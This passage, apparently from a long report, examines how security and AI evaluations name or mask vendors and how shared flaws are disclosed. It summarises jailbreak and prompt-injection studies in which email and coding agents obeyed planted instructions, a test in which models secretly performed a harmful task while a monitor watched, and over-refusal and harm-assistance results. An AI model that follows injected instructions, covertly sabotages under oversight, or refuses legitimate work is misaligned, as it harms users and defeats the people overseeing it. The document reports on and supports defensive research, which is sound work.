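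Readers could sort MITRE's results, just as they could sort the named table in the invented study, so MITRE's refusal to rank meant only that any ranking would be someone else's. The rankings buyers saw came from companies with products to sell, and each company could choose its counting rule after seeing the results. MITRE doesn't endorse or validate such analyses. A tester can try to restrict them by contract, but it can't stop a journalist or a buyer from calculating a ranking.

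### What the raw data made possible

The same openness let IT-Administrator check the claims and look at each attack separately. One product raised no high-grade alert at any of the 62 steps in the Scattered Spider attack, which relied heavily on cloud services and stolen identities. It caught 23 of the 28 steps in the Mustang Panda attack, which used more traditional malware. A company that keeps everything on its own computers could reasonably consider that product, but a company that works in the cloud should avoid it.

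Detection scores didn't predict the number of false alarms either. One product in the top third for detection raised twelve, while two below-average products raised nine each. A buyer with a small security team might prefer a product that misses a few steps but rarely interrupts the team with false alarms.

Few buyers will do this work. Forrester reports that many security staff struggle to interpret the results, because there is a lot of data and MITRE hasn't said which outcomes indicate better performance. This criticism may seem inconsistent with Forrester's own insistence that the evaluations have no winners, but a tester can explain its measurements without ranking anybody. MITRE could say, for example, that a few alerts that tell the whole story are better than hundreds of separate ones. Forrester does say so, and it names CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET as products that raised only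 a handful for each scenario, and Sophos and Trend Micro as products that raised hundreds. It adds that security staff might never see some of those hundreds, because many were low-priority alerts that the product can hide. (Forrester sells advice to buyers and publishes its own evaluation of this market, so it benefits when the public data are hard to read.)

MITRE could also publish its own strict count beside the raw data, though this would be a score, which MITRE has ruled out. Vendors would still advertise whatever suited them, but buyers could compare each claim with a count made under a rule MITRE had set before the test.

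### Why did vendors leave?

Thirty vendors took part in 2022 and 29 in 2023, by Techzine's count (other sources give 30 or 31 for 2023). The number fell to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in 2025, so the results did not cover three of the best-known products.

All three gave much the same reason. In *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, Selvaraj (2025) wrote that Microsoft wanted to focus on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers. Palo Alto Networks recalled that its product had detected 100% of the techniques in the previous two evaluations, then also cited its engineering and testing resources.

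Other people gave more reasons in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025):

- Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time. Clancy also conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard, and that an annual forum where vendors helped to set its objectives had lapsed.
- Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, a company that was preparing to enter the 2026 round, pointed to the counting of alerts, which began in 2024, and to the new cloud attacks.
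- Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily to win publicity and gain little real security. Gofman also thought that budget pressure on MITRE had given some vendors an opportunity to step back.

Techzine blames the design of the 2024 round. MITRE had added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic, but some vendors responded with settings that turned all kinds of noise into alerts, which no customer would want. Some results also depended on earlier ones, so one missed alert could count as two failures.

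The refusal to rank doesn't explain the fall in participation well, because MITRE had the same policy when about 30 vendors took part. The harder test, the new measurements and the lapsed forum fit the timing better. The policy may still have contributed indirectly. If every vendor can announce 100%, the announcement impresses fewer customers, and the publicity may no longer justify the engineers' time. A vendor that has already advertised a perfect result also has little to gain from a harder test. No vendor has publicly given either reason.

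Some evidence suggests that vendors weren't trying to avoid comparison. In September 2026 the British testing company SE Labs announced the first public round of a rival programme, PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants, all of which had taken part in MITRE's evaluations at some point. PIVOT will publish rankings, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026). Palo Alto Networks left an unranked test, citing its resources, and a year later was taking part in a ranked one. That may simply be because PIVOT takes less of its engineers' time. The company had also been able to try the test first, in a private pilot run by SE Labs. The results are due in January 2027, and analysts from Gartner and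 Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. Vendors that do badly may be less willing to come back.

MITRE has tried to win vendors back. It planned to revive the forum for 2026, and in February it set up an advisory council to stabilise the wider ATT&CK programme. In a May press release, the security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations and advertised detections "across 100% of attack steps" in its previous evaluation. MITRE had published no 2026 enterprise results by early December, but the last two sets came out on 11 December 2024 and 10 December 2025, so it is too early to say whether participation has recovered.

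### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. The tests were mainly about how a model behaves, such as whether it helps a user do harm or flatters a deluded user. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025), covers four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two of Anthropic's own (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4).

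Bowman and colleagues write that they did not prioritise precise numerical comparisons. They had more knowledge of their own models and more access to them, and had built their test software for Claude. That software made the OpenAI models use tools in an unfamiliar way, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI had also relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models, so the results don't show how ChatGPT or the Claude app would have behaved. The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

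The report nevertheless compares the models throughout. Its opening summary states that o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall", and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse, especially in helping users do harm. The first statement is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor's models. Charts show each named model's average score on each kind of behaviour. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean nothing, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but say that clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour.

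The order depended on the test, even within the one report:

- The opening summary puts o4-mini level with Anthropic's models or ahead of them. A later passage groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures.
- In the main test of harmful requests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. When a different automated tester looked for weaknesses, o3 had no advantage over them.
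- On inappropriate refusals, o3 had the worst result, with high scores in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

In another test, a model had to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while a second model watched. The Claude models succeeded at the hidden task much more often, which would make them look more dangerous in a sorted table. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to general ability under their test conditions. Their software did not carry a model's private reasoning over between turns, and they warn that this could particularly have hurt o3 and o4-mini, which reason at every turn. Those two models may therefore have looked safer partly because Anthropic's software handicapped them.

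A journalist could have used the report to write one accurate headline about Anthropic finding a rival's model at least as well behaved as its own, and another about OpenAI's general-purpose models helping with crimes more readily than Claude. Neither headline would have had room for the warnings about comparability. For some of the tests, Bowman and colleagues recommend concluding only that every model will do the harmful thing under certain prompts.

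The results describe older models, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 by the time the findings appeared. Bowman and colleagues already reported significant progress on misuse in Opus 4.1.

### The AI Agent Index

A tester can also name products without publishing any measurements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) describes 30 widely used AI agents by filling in the same 45 fields for each. The fields include which model the agent uses, when it asks for approval, whether it runs in a restricted environment and whether outsiders have tested it. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers. They tried some of the agents' interfaces but ran no experiments.

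The index uses "None" when the researchers confirmed that a feature is absent, and "None found" when they found no public information about it. Without this distinction, readers could mistake missing information for a missing safeguard. The index uses "Not applicable" for fields that are irrelevant to a particular agent.

Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments for four of the 30 agents, which they incorporated. Most entries therefore rest on what the researchers could find, although a second person reviewed every one. Developers can still submit corrections through an online form. A developer that sees "None found" beside a safeguard it does have can fix the entry by publishing the information. In a test like the invented study, E's vendor would have to improve its product and wait for somebody to repeat the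 test to change its result.

The paper's prose mostly uses pooled figures, such as the 135 of 240 safety-related entries for which the researchers found no public information. But the paper also states that transparency varies substantially between developers, and that only four of the 30 agents come with safety evaluations of the agent itself. That second statement divides the products into groups of four and 26, and readers can use the named entries to see which agents are in each group.

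Anyone could rank the agents by how many fields have an entry other than "None found". Suppose one developer states publicly that its agent has had no outside testing, while another commissioned a thorough outside test but never disclosed it. The first agent gets "None" and the second "None found", so the first would rank higher on that field. Such a ranking would measure how much developers disclose, which is what the researchers set out to document, but a buyer who mistook it for a security ranking could choose the untested agent.

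## How have AI studies withheld or masked vendors' names, and at what cost?

The AI Agent Index names 30 agents but publishes no test results for them. Other studies of AI systems publish results without naming the vendors. Some testers promised discretion in exchange for access to a company's models. Others did not yet trust their measurements, or cared more about the testing method than the scores.

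### DEF CON 31

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, spent two and a half days trying to make language models misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the companies that supplied the models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The public knew which companies took part, but not which company's model gave each answer.

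AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an account by one of the organisers, says that a few vendors were interested before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and none afterwards. People were publicising every embarrassing chatbot answer they could get, and the vendors' lawyers and communications staff thought the organisers would do the same. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event. A successful trial with students in March and support from the White House revived the plan. By the end of the negotiations, the organisers had agreed to anonymise the models and to wait six months before disclosing what participants found. The account doesn't say whether any vendor would have refused without anonymity, and the White House's support may have mattered more.

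The final report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), discusses the eight models as a group. It could still describe which strategies worked, such as asking a model to play a role or write a story. But the 17,000 conversations carried no vendor labels, even though some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training and others a model with extra layers of protection around it. A reader who finds a harmful answer in the data therefore can't tell whether it got past several safeguards or hardly any. Labels such as "research model" and "model with safety layers" would have helped without naming anyone, although with only eight companies they might have revealed some of their identities.

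Masking also made it harder to check for bias. The report's authors included staff of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the test, and all the partners received the report in advance for review. The authors state that they worked independently. Readers can't check whether the authors favored those two companies, because they can't tell which results are Cohere's or Google's.

The next year, the organisers tested and named a single model, the openly available OLMo, as CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* recounts. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* promised to make all the data public soon after the conference. Testing only one model solved the labelling problem, but it meant buyers could not use the results to compare products.

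### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies (AI Security Institute, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). So for most of the 30 or so systems, there had been no public report before this masked one.

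Masking suits the report's purpose of showing trends. Many of its charts plot the best result any model had achieved by a given date, so readers can see how fast the field is moving without knowing who held the record. These charts don't show how models that never held the record performed.

The missing names matter more in the report's findings on safeguards. For certain categories of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute reports a 40-fold difference between models in the expert work needed to get past safeguards, from 10 minutes to seven hours. It also found that safeguards vary in strength between models and that every system it tested had weaknesses. A company choosing a model would want to know which one took seven hours. Without the names, it can't tell whether the difference reflects one developer's progress over six months, in which case it should upgrade, or one developer's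 lead over another, in which case it should consider switching.

The AI Security Institute has since published results that name the models. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. It later put two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the closed ones.

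These evaluations measure how well a model can attack, while the 40-fold figure measures how well a model's safeguards resist misuse. A vendor can advertise a high score for attack ability even as the public reads it as a warning, but it gains nothing from being named as the maker of the model whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes.

Other testers publish such comparisons. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked their safeguards from least to most secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from each model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The institute measured something similar in hours of expert work.

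Masking can also confuse readers about results in which the models are named. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for business readers, reports that the institute tested 22 "anonymised" models in 1.8 million attempts and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. It warns companies that they can no longer leave security to trusted vendors, but doesn't say which vendors did better. Those figures match the institute's spring 2025 competition with Gray Swan. That competition hid the models' names only from the participants, so the article could have included the comparison its readers needed.

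### The AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons masked the results of its security benchmark because the benchmark was a draft, meant to show that the method worked before a leaderboard followed. While a benchmark is in development, MLCommons tests only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and reports the results anonymously (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, *AILuminate Security*, 2025).

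The team sent 1,200 requests to each of 39 systems, first as written and then disguised with various jailbreak tactics. A language model judged every response. The average share of acceptable responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Under attack, 35 systems got a lower grade. Of these, 29 dropped by one grade and six by two, including five that went from "Good" to "Poor".

The judge's errors are a good reason not to attach names to these grades. In a check against responses with known labels, it passed 17.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. If those error rates held for a tested system, it would appear to give harmful responses 29.7% of the time even if it never gave one, and 82.9% of the time if it always did. The average observed rate under attack, 39.9%, would correspond to a true rate of about 19%:

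(39.9 − 29.7) / (82.9 − 29.7) ≈ 0.19.

The same error rates also can't have applied to the undisguised requests. The judge flagged only 20.1% of those responses, but at those rates it would have flagged 29.7% even if every response had been harmless. One explanation is that it wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless responses when the request was undisguised, in which case part of the measured drop under attack comes from the judge. Another is that the error rates from the check don't apply to the tested systems at all.

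The grading reduces the effect of the judge's errors by comparing every system with a reference system scored by the same judge, so errors that affect all systems equally largely cancel out. But a judge may misread one system's style of answering more often than another's, and a vendor named as "Poor" on this evidence would have had a fair complaint. MLCommons says in its FAQ that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

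Masking also affected how carefully the team tested. To cover as many systems as possible, the team did not make sure each one worked correctly in the benchmark, and it skipped any that failed. Goel and colleagues write that they did not see this as an issue because the results were anonymous. A named vendor would probably have asked whether its model had been set up properly. Readers also can't tell whether the 39 systems include models from Google or NVIDIA, both of which release open-weight models and employ co-authors of the paper.

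The paper's conclusion gives a reason to name vendors. Goel and colleagues write that companies that fix jailbreaks quickly have no way to show it in the market, and that without good independent measurement the most secure vendors have little incentive to keep improving. A table of de-identified systems can't provide that incentive. The masking was meant to be temporary, and MLCommons planned to publish a full version with "public leaderboards with identified results" in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026 its website still listed only the masked draft, and no named version appears to have followed. The models covered by the draft have aged in the meantime.

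### The joint agent tests

Government testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission have run several joint exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which was about AI agents. It labels the main models A to F and explains that the participants were primarily interested in learning how to test agents, rather than in the test results.

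In one half of the exercise, two models carried out tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information, in nine languages. Model A, a larger closed model, behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open one, in 23%. Model A did better in every language. Because the models aren't named, readers can't use these results to choose between them.

The purpose was to study methods, and the other half shows that masking can get in the way of checking those too. Models E and F, both open, attempted hacking exercises at several temperatures (levels of randomness). Seah and colleagues found that E did worse at higher temperatures while F was largely unaffected. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, reports the opposite, that F got worse and E was largely unaffected.

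The summary has probably swapped the two models' labels, since two separate analyses in the full report have them the other way round. If the models were named, any researcher could download both and check. The AI Security Institute recommends, based on the finding, choosing the temperature separately for each model before testing it. Without the names, someone who uses one of these two models can't tell whether the warning is about theirs.

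### METR's terms

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, agreed to be discreet in exchange for unusually deep access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names all four companies and sets out the terms on which they took part.

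| Term | Effect on the public report |
|---|---|
| A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of any of its non-public information | Readers can't tell whether another company began the process and left |
| A company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself | Some facts may be missing or appear without a company's name |
| Each company received a draft one week before the planned publication date | Companies could comment, and METR made minor edits |
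| No company had a right to approve the public report | METR decided on its own conclusions |

METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the terms and smaller decisions.

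A vendor's silent exit could distort a comparison more than any redaction. In the invented study, the vendor of E would have the most reason to leave. The team could then truthfully report that 66 of 400 attempts succeeded against the other four assistants and that the data showed no clear difference between any two of them. Readers would never learn that 40 attempts had succeeded against E. Nothing in METR's report suggests that a company left, but under such terms the report would read the same if one had.

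METR writes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose, but it stands by its conclusions. Because it published the terms, readers know that the absence of a comparison between the companies was a choice rather than a finding that all four are alike.

### Names without the products

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose better ways to measure how reliably coding agents produce correct and secure code. They note in an ethics section that differences in scores could affect the reputations of named commercial tools. For the sake of fairness, they therefore promise to report "only aggregate, reproducible metrics" and not to describe the agents beyond the tasks tested.

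The rest of the paper doesn't fit that promise well. It gives separate scores for three agents labelled "codex", "agent-x" and "claude-code", and in one experiment it ranks them in that order, which apparently puts Claude Code last. The scores are aggregate only in that each combines many attempts by the same agent, though a reader might take the word to mean that results were pooled across products.

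The labels are also misleading, because neither commercial product took part in that experiment. "Codex" was OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the researchers called directly. "Claude-code" and "agent-x" were both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different names in their instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, "codex" scored 1.000, "agent-x" 0.988 and "claude-code" 0.793, so nearly all of the gap between first and last place was between two copies of the same model. Jiang and colleagues state clearly that the three agents in the paper's main experiments were simulations with randomly chosen skill levels. The real Claude Code appears only in a small pilot, where it solved one of five tasks.

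The concern for fairness was reasonable, but labels such as "Sonnet 4.6, prompt 1" would have been fairer. The paper instead puts two companies' product names beside numbers that don't measure their products.

### Can readers undo the labels?

A label protects a vendor only if nobody can work out what it stands for. Several of these studies left clues.

| Masked results | Clues that narrow the search |
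|---|---|
| Trends Report | The two models with very different safeguards came out six months apart. The institute later published named results for hacking exercises, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark | The team drew its candidates from a public list of the top 100 open models on 28 August 2025. The undisguised requests came from its practice set, which is public |
| Joint agent tests | The report gives each model's relative size, whether it is open, which languages some of them officially support, and exact technical settings for two of them. Many of the tests are public |

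None of these clues proves an identity by itself. For example, the institute's named hacking results might help a reader identify some points in the earlier charts of hacking ability, but not the two models in the safeguards comparison.

Repeating the test is a more powerful way to unmask the products. Suppose the invented study had masked its results, and a competitor ran the same attack 100 times against each of the five assistants. If the original rates were accurate, E would come last again more than 99% of the time, so the competitor could be almost certain that E was System 3, the one with 40 successes. A and B would swap places in nearly a quarter of reruns, so their labels would stay uncertain. Masking therefore gives the least protection to a product that stands out, even though its vendor is often the one that most wanted masking.

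Open-weight models are especially easy to retest because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running the same version. A vendor can change or withdraw a model that it hosts itself, and outsiders can then no longer repeat the test. MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret, which prevents an exact rerun of the second half of its benchmark.

Vendors can reveal which systems are theirs if the tester has told them their labels. A's vendor would want to announce that it is System 2, with only 12 successful attacks. The remaining four systems average 23.5 successes, so B's vendor, with 15, would look better if it identified itself too. The same reasoning then applies to C and D, after which readers can identify E by elimination. A tester can prevent this by forbidding vendors to reveal their labels or by not telling them which labels are theirs.

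Readers may also guess wrong. If they decide on weak evidence that a certain company made the model that failed in 10 minutes, the company can deny it, but the tester may have promised not to confirm or correct any guesses. Masking can then hurt a vendor whose results would have looked respectable in a table that named the vendors.

### Access in exchange for discretion

The best defence of these arrangements is that some of the data would not exist without them. METR could not have tested the companies' internal models from outside. The organisers of DEF CON 31 had cancelled their event for lack of vendors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If it embarrassed a company, it might not see that company's next model before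 release.

Private results can also protect users, even those who never see a ranking. The UK government says that AI companies work with the institute to strengthen their safeguards in response to its findings. It is less clear how much companies do without public pressure. In the spam experiment by He, Lee and colleagues, organisations that received only private reports did not significantly improve over six months.

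The need for access is a weaker reason to mask names when anyone can buy the product, and weakest when anyone can download the model. MLCommons needed no vendor's permission to test 39 open-weight systems, and the international network needed none for Models E and F, so both need other reasons for masking. The error rates of MLCommons's judge are a good reason. The network's interest in method is a weaker one, because others could have checked its finding about temperature if they had known the names.

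Even where testers need access, the terms seem to be negotiable. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports to companies for approval, but in the 2026 pilot it gave up less editorial control and received more non-public information. The British institute still depends on voluntary agreements, yet it has published named evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and helped run a competition that ranked their models by name. Naming a company evidently doesn't always end the relationship, although companies may object less to results that flatter them.

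Discretion also does not guarantee testers access to new models. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so the British public could not find out the full list.

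## How are competing vendors told of a shared flaw, and how are their responses reported?

A team that masks vendors' names in public still has to tell the vendors privately what it found. With one vendor, coordinated disclosure means agreeing on a fix and a publication date. A flaw that several competitors share is harder to handle, because the first company to release a fix may show attackers what to try on the others' products.

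*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers flaws shared by several vendors. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, developed the guidelines with a US government agency. They cite a survey of about 400 researchers, in which 92% practised some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything without waiting for a fix. Much of the working practice comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors and publishes notes about the flaws.

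### From discovery to publication

The team first has to work out which vendors have the flaw. FIRST distinguishes upstream vendors, which supply a technology to other companies, from peer vendors, which use the same technology independently of each other. In the invented study, the specification's maintainers are upstream. The vendors of A to E are peers, and so is every company whose assistant the team didn't test. A researcher can rarely identify everyone who uses a shared component. FIRST also warns that some vendors withhold information to gain an advantage over competitors, so a vendor that knows who else uses the component may not help.

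A web server flaw called httpoxy spread for years because nobody checked whether similar software had it. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but a wide investigation began only in 2016, after evidence emerged of an attack in the wild. That investigation produced 14 CVE identifiers. Similarly, one program for looking up internet addresses had a defence against a serious flaw in 1999, but many others added it only in 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack.

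Next, the team notifies the vendors, preferably all at once. If it notifies only one, the others won't know about the flaw, and their customers won't know whether the announced repair covers them. CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* warns that one-to-one messages don't scale well, and here the team, the five vendors and the maintainers form 21 possible pairs among seven parties. A coordinator can relay messages, find missing contacts and give a second opinion in a dispute. The vendors don't need to see each other's results at this stage, so the team can send each one a description of the shared flaw and only its own count of successful attacks.

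The parties then agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes. CERT/CC typically plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, unless it negotiates another date with the reporter. An older copy of CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that 45 days can be a tough deadline for a large organisation. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, allows 120 days, while FIRST asks only for a "reasonable" period. Cases with many vendors usually need more time, but a long embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists vendors with incompatible disclosure policies as a common problem.

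Suppose A's vendor has a repair ready after 20 days and E's vendor needs 80. A's customers would benefit from an immediate release, but anyone who compares the old and new versions of A may discover the flaw and try it on E. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* concludes that there is no single right answer. It recommends reminding vendors that they will probably meet again in later cases, and that a company that keeps releasing early may be left out of them. Coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor they can't trust to cooperate, which protects the other vendors' customers but leaves that vendor's customers less protected.

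If the flaw leaks anyway, FIRST advises vendors to give the fix higher priority and tell users how to protect themselves in the meantime. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner. FIRST also describes a middle course, common when many vendors have the flaw, of announcing which products are affected, how bad the problem could be and when the details will follow, without hinting at how the attack works. In April 2016 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave five days' notice of a release with several important security fixes, so that other companies could have staff ready.

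When the embargo ends, the vendors release their fixes and the team or the coordinator publishes. CERT/CC prefers vendors to assign CVE identifiers for their own products, but assigns them itself if the vendors can't or won't. Its notes list each vendor it contacted and that vendor's status. Vendors can add a statement, even after publication, and CERT/CC prints it word for word.

### A CERT/CC note on eight AI services

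CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (25 April 2025) applies this format to AI. Two researchers had each found a way to steer a conversation so that it bypassed models' safety rules. Almost identical wording worked on services from several companies, which CERT/CC treats as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. The note lists eight services as vulnerable to one jailbreak, and all of them except Meta's as vulnerable to the other too.

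| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Overall status | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | No entry | None |

The note's text names DeepSeek among the services on which both jailbreaks worked, although DeepSeek looks best in this list because it alone replied and has the only reassuring status. In its statement, DeepSeek accepts that the report described a "traditional jailbreak attack" but denies that the model revealed real internal information or that the problem was a flaw in the system's architecture. DeepSeek therefore seems to have disputed what kind of flaw this was, not whether the jailbreak worked.

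"Unknown" is also easy to misread. It means that a vendor hadn't given CERT/CC its position, although CERT/CC's own text had already named the vendor's service as vulnerable. The note says that various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement and doesn't identify the services that changed. A missing statement also isn't good evidence that a vendor ignores reports. Cullen, who wrote this note, also wrote one in January 2025 about a single vendor, OpenAI, which did supply a statement and thanked the researcher.

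### Vendors that won't take the report

A team may find that a vendor has no address for security reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories, then searched the vendors' websites and the main flaw-reporting platforms. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%), two of which may have gone out of business. Another 40% had bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact.

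Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. This matters when a product combines one company's harness with another's model. The harness vendor may receive a report about a flaw that only the model's developer can fix, and a researcher may not know which model the product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that such vendors either forward reports or disclose which AI services they depend on.

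Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of AI flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws they can describe as traditional security failures. Seven vendors excluded certain flaws as expected model behaviour, and eight excluded reports that showed too little practical harm. Google sends abuse risks to a separate reporting channel because they are "often inherent to product features". OpenAI argued in its policy that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because the company can't fix them directly.

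Five vendors excluded flaws that a tester couldn't reproduce consistently, which is awkward for attacks that work only some of the time. In the invented study, the attack succeeded against A in 12% of attempts. If A's vendor tried it ten times, it would have a 28% chance of seeing no success (0.88¹⁰) and might reject a true report. The attack succeeded against E in 40% of attempts, so E's vendor would have less than a 1% chance of seeing no success in ten tries. The report should therefore state how many attempts the team made, so the vendor knows how many to make.

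A company's written policy is also only a rough guide to what it does. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, but Cursor had fixed some, including one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on the user's computer.

### Acknowledged but not repaired

The largest disclosure effort among these studies involved email agents, AI systems that read and manage a user's mailbox. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) sent emails to test mailboxes that imitated technical messages about the mailbox's state. In the current version of the paper, dated August 2026 or later, all 63 applications eventually carried out the instructions planted in them, usually within two attempts. The researchers used only their own accounts and invented data.

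They notified 67 vendors, which comprised the makers of the 63 applications and of four frameworks for building such agents.

| | Frameworks | Applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors notified | 4 | 63 | 67 |
| Vendors that acknowledged the risk | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| CVE identifiers | – | – | 16 |

The flaws behind the 16 identifiers were still unrepaired when the paper appeared. Identifiers normally help customers check whether they are affected, but publishing these would also have helped attackers find products with no defence. Wu and colleagues therefore withheld the identifiers and the vendors' names. A table of acknowledgements would make these 22 vendors look more responsible than the other 45, though acknowledgement alone had not protected their customers.

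The masking hides less than it seems to, because all 63 applications failed. An attacker loses little by not knowing which ones the researchers tested. Customers could reasonably assume that their own email agent has the flaw too, although this would be unfair to a vendor that had added a defence without announcing it. The paper also names the six models it ran in the applications. An attack took an average of 1.41 attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so readers can compare the models' developers but not the vendors whose products failed.

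A fix may be possible. Wu and colleagues built a prototype that checks an email's claims against the mail provider's records before the agent acts. None of 480 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 353 of 480 when there was no defence.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed eight coding agents, which they labelled A1 to A8. The masking was meant to last only while disclosure was under way. They got five of the agents to run commands chosen by an attacker without the user's approval. Their table of disclosures has 15 entries.

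| Agent | Entries | Status in the table |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | Duplicate |
| A2 | 4 | 1 with a CVE identifier, 2 duplicates, 1 reported |
| A3 | 3 | Reported |
| A4 | 5 | Reported |
| A8 | 2 | 1 with a CVE identifier, 1 reported |

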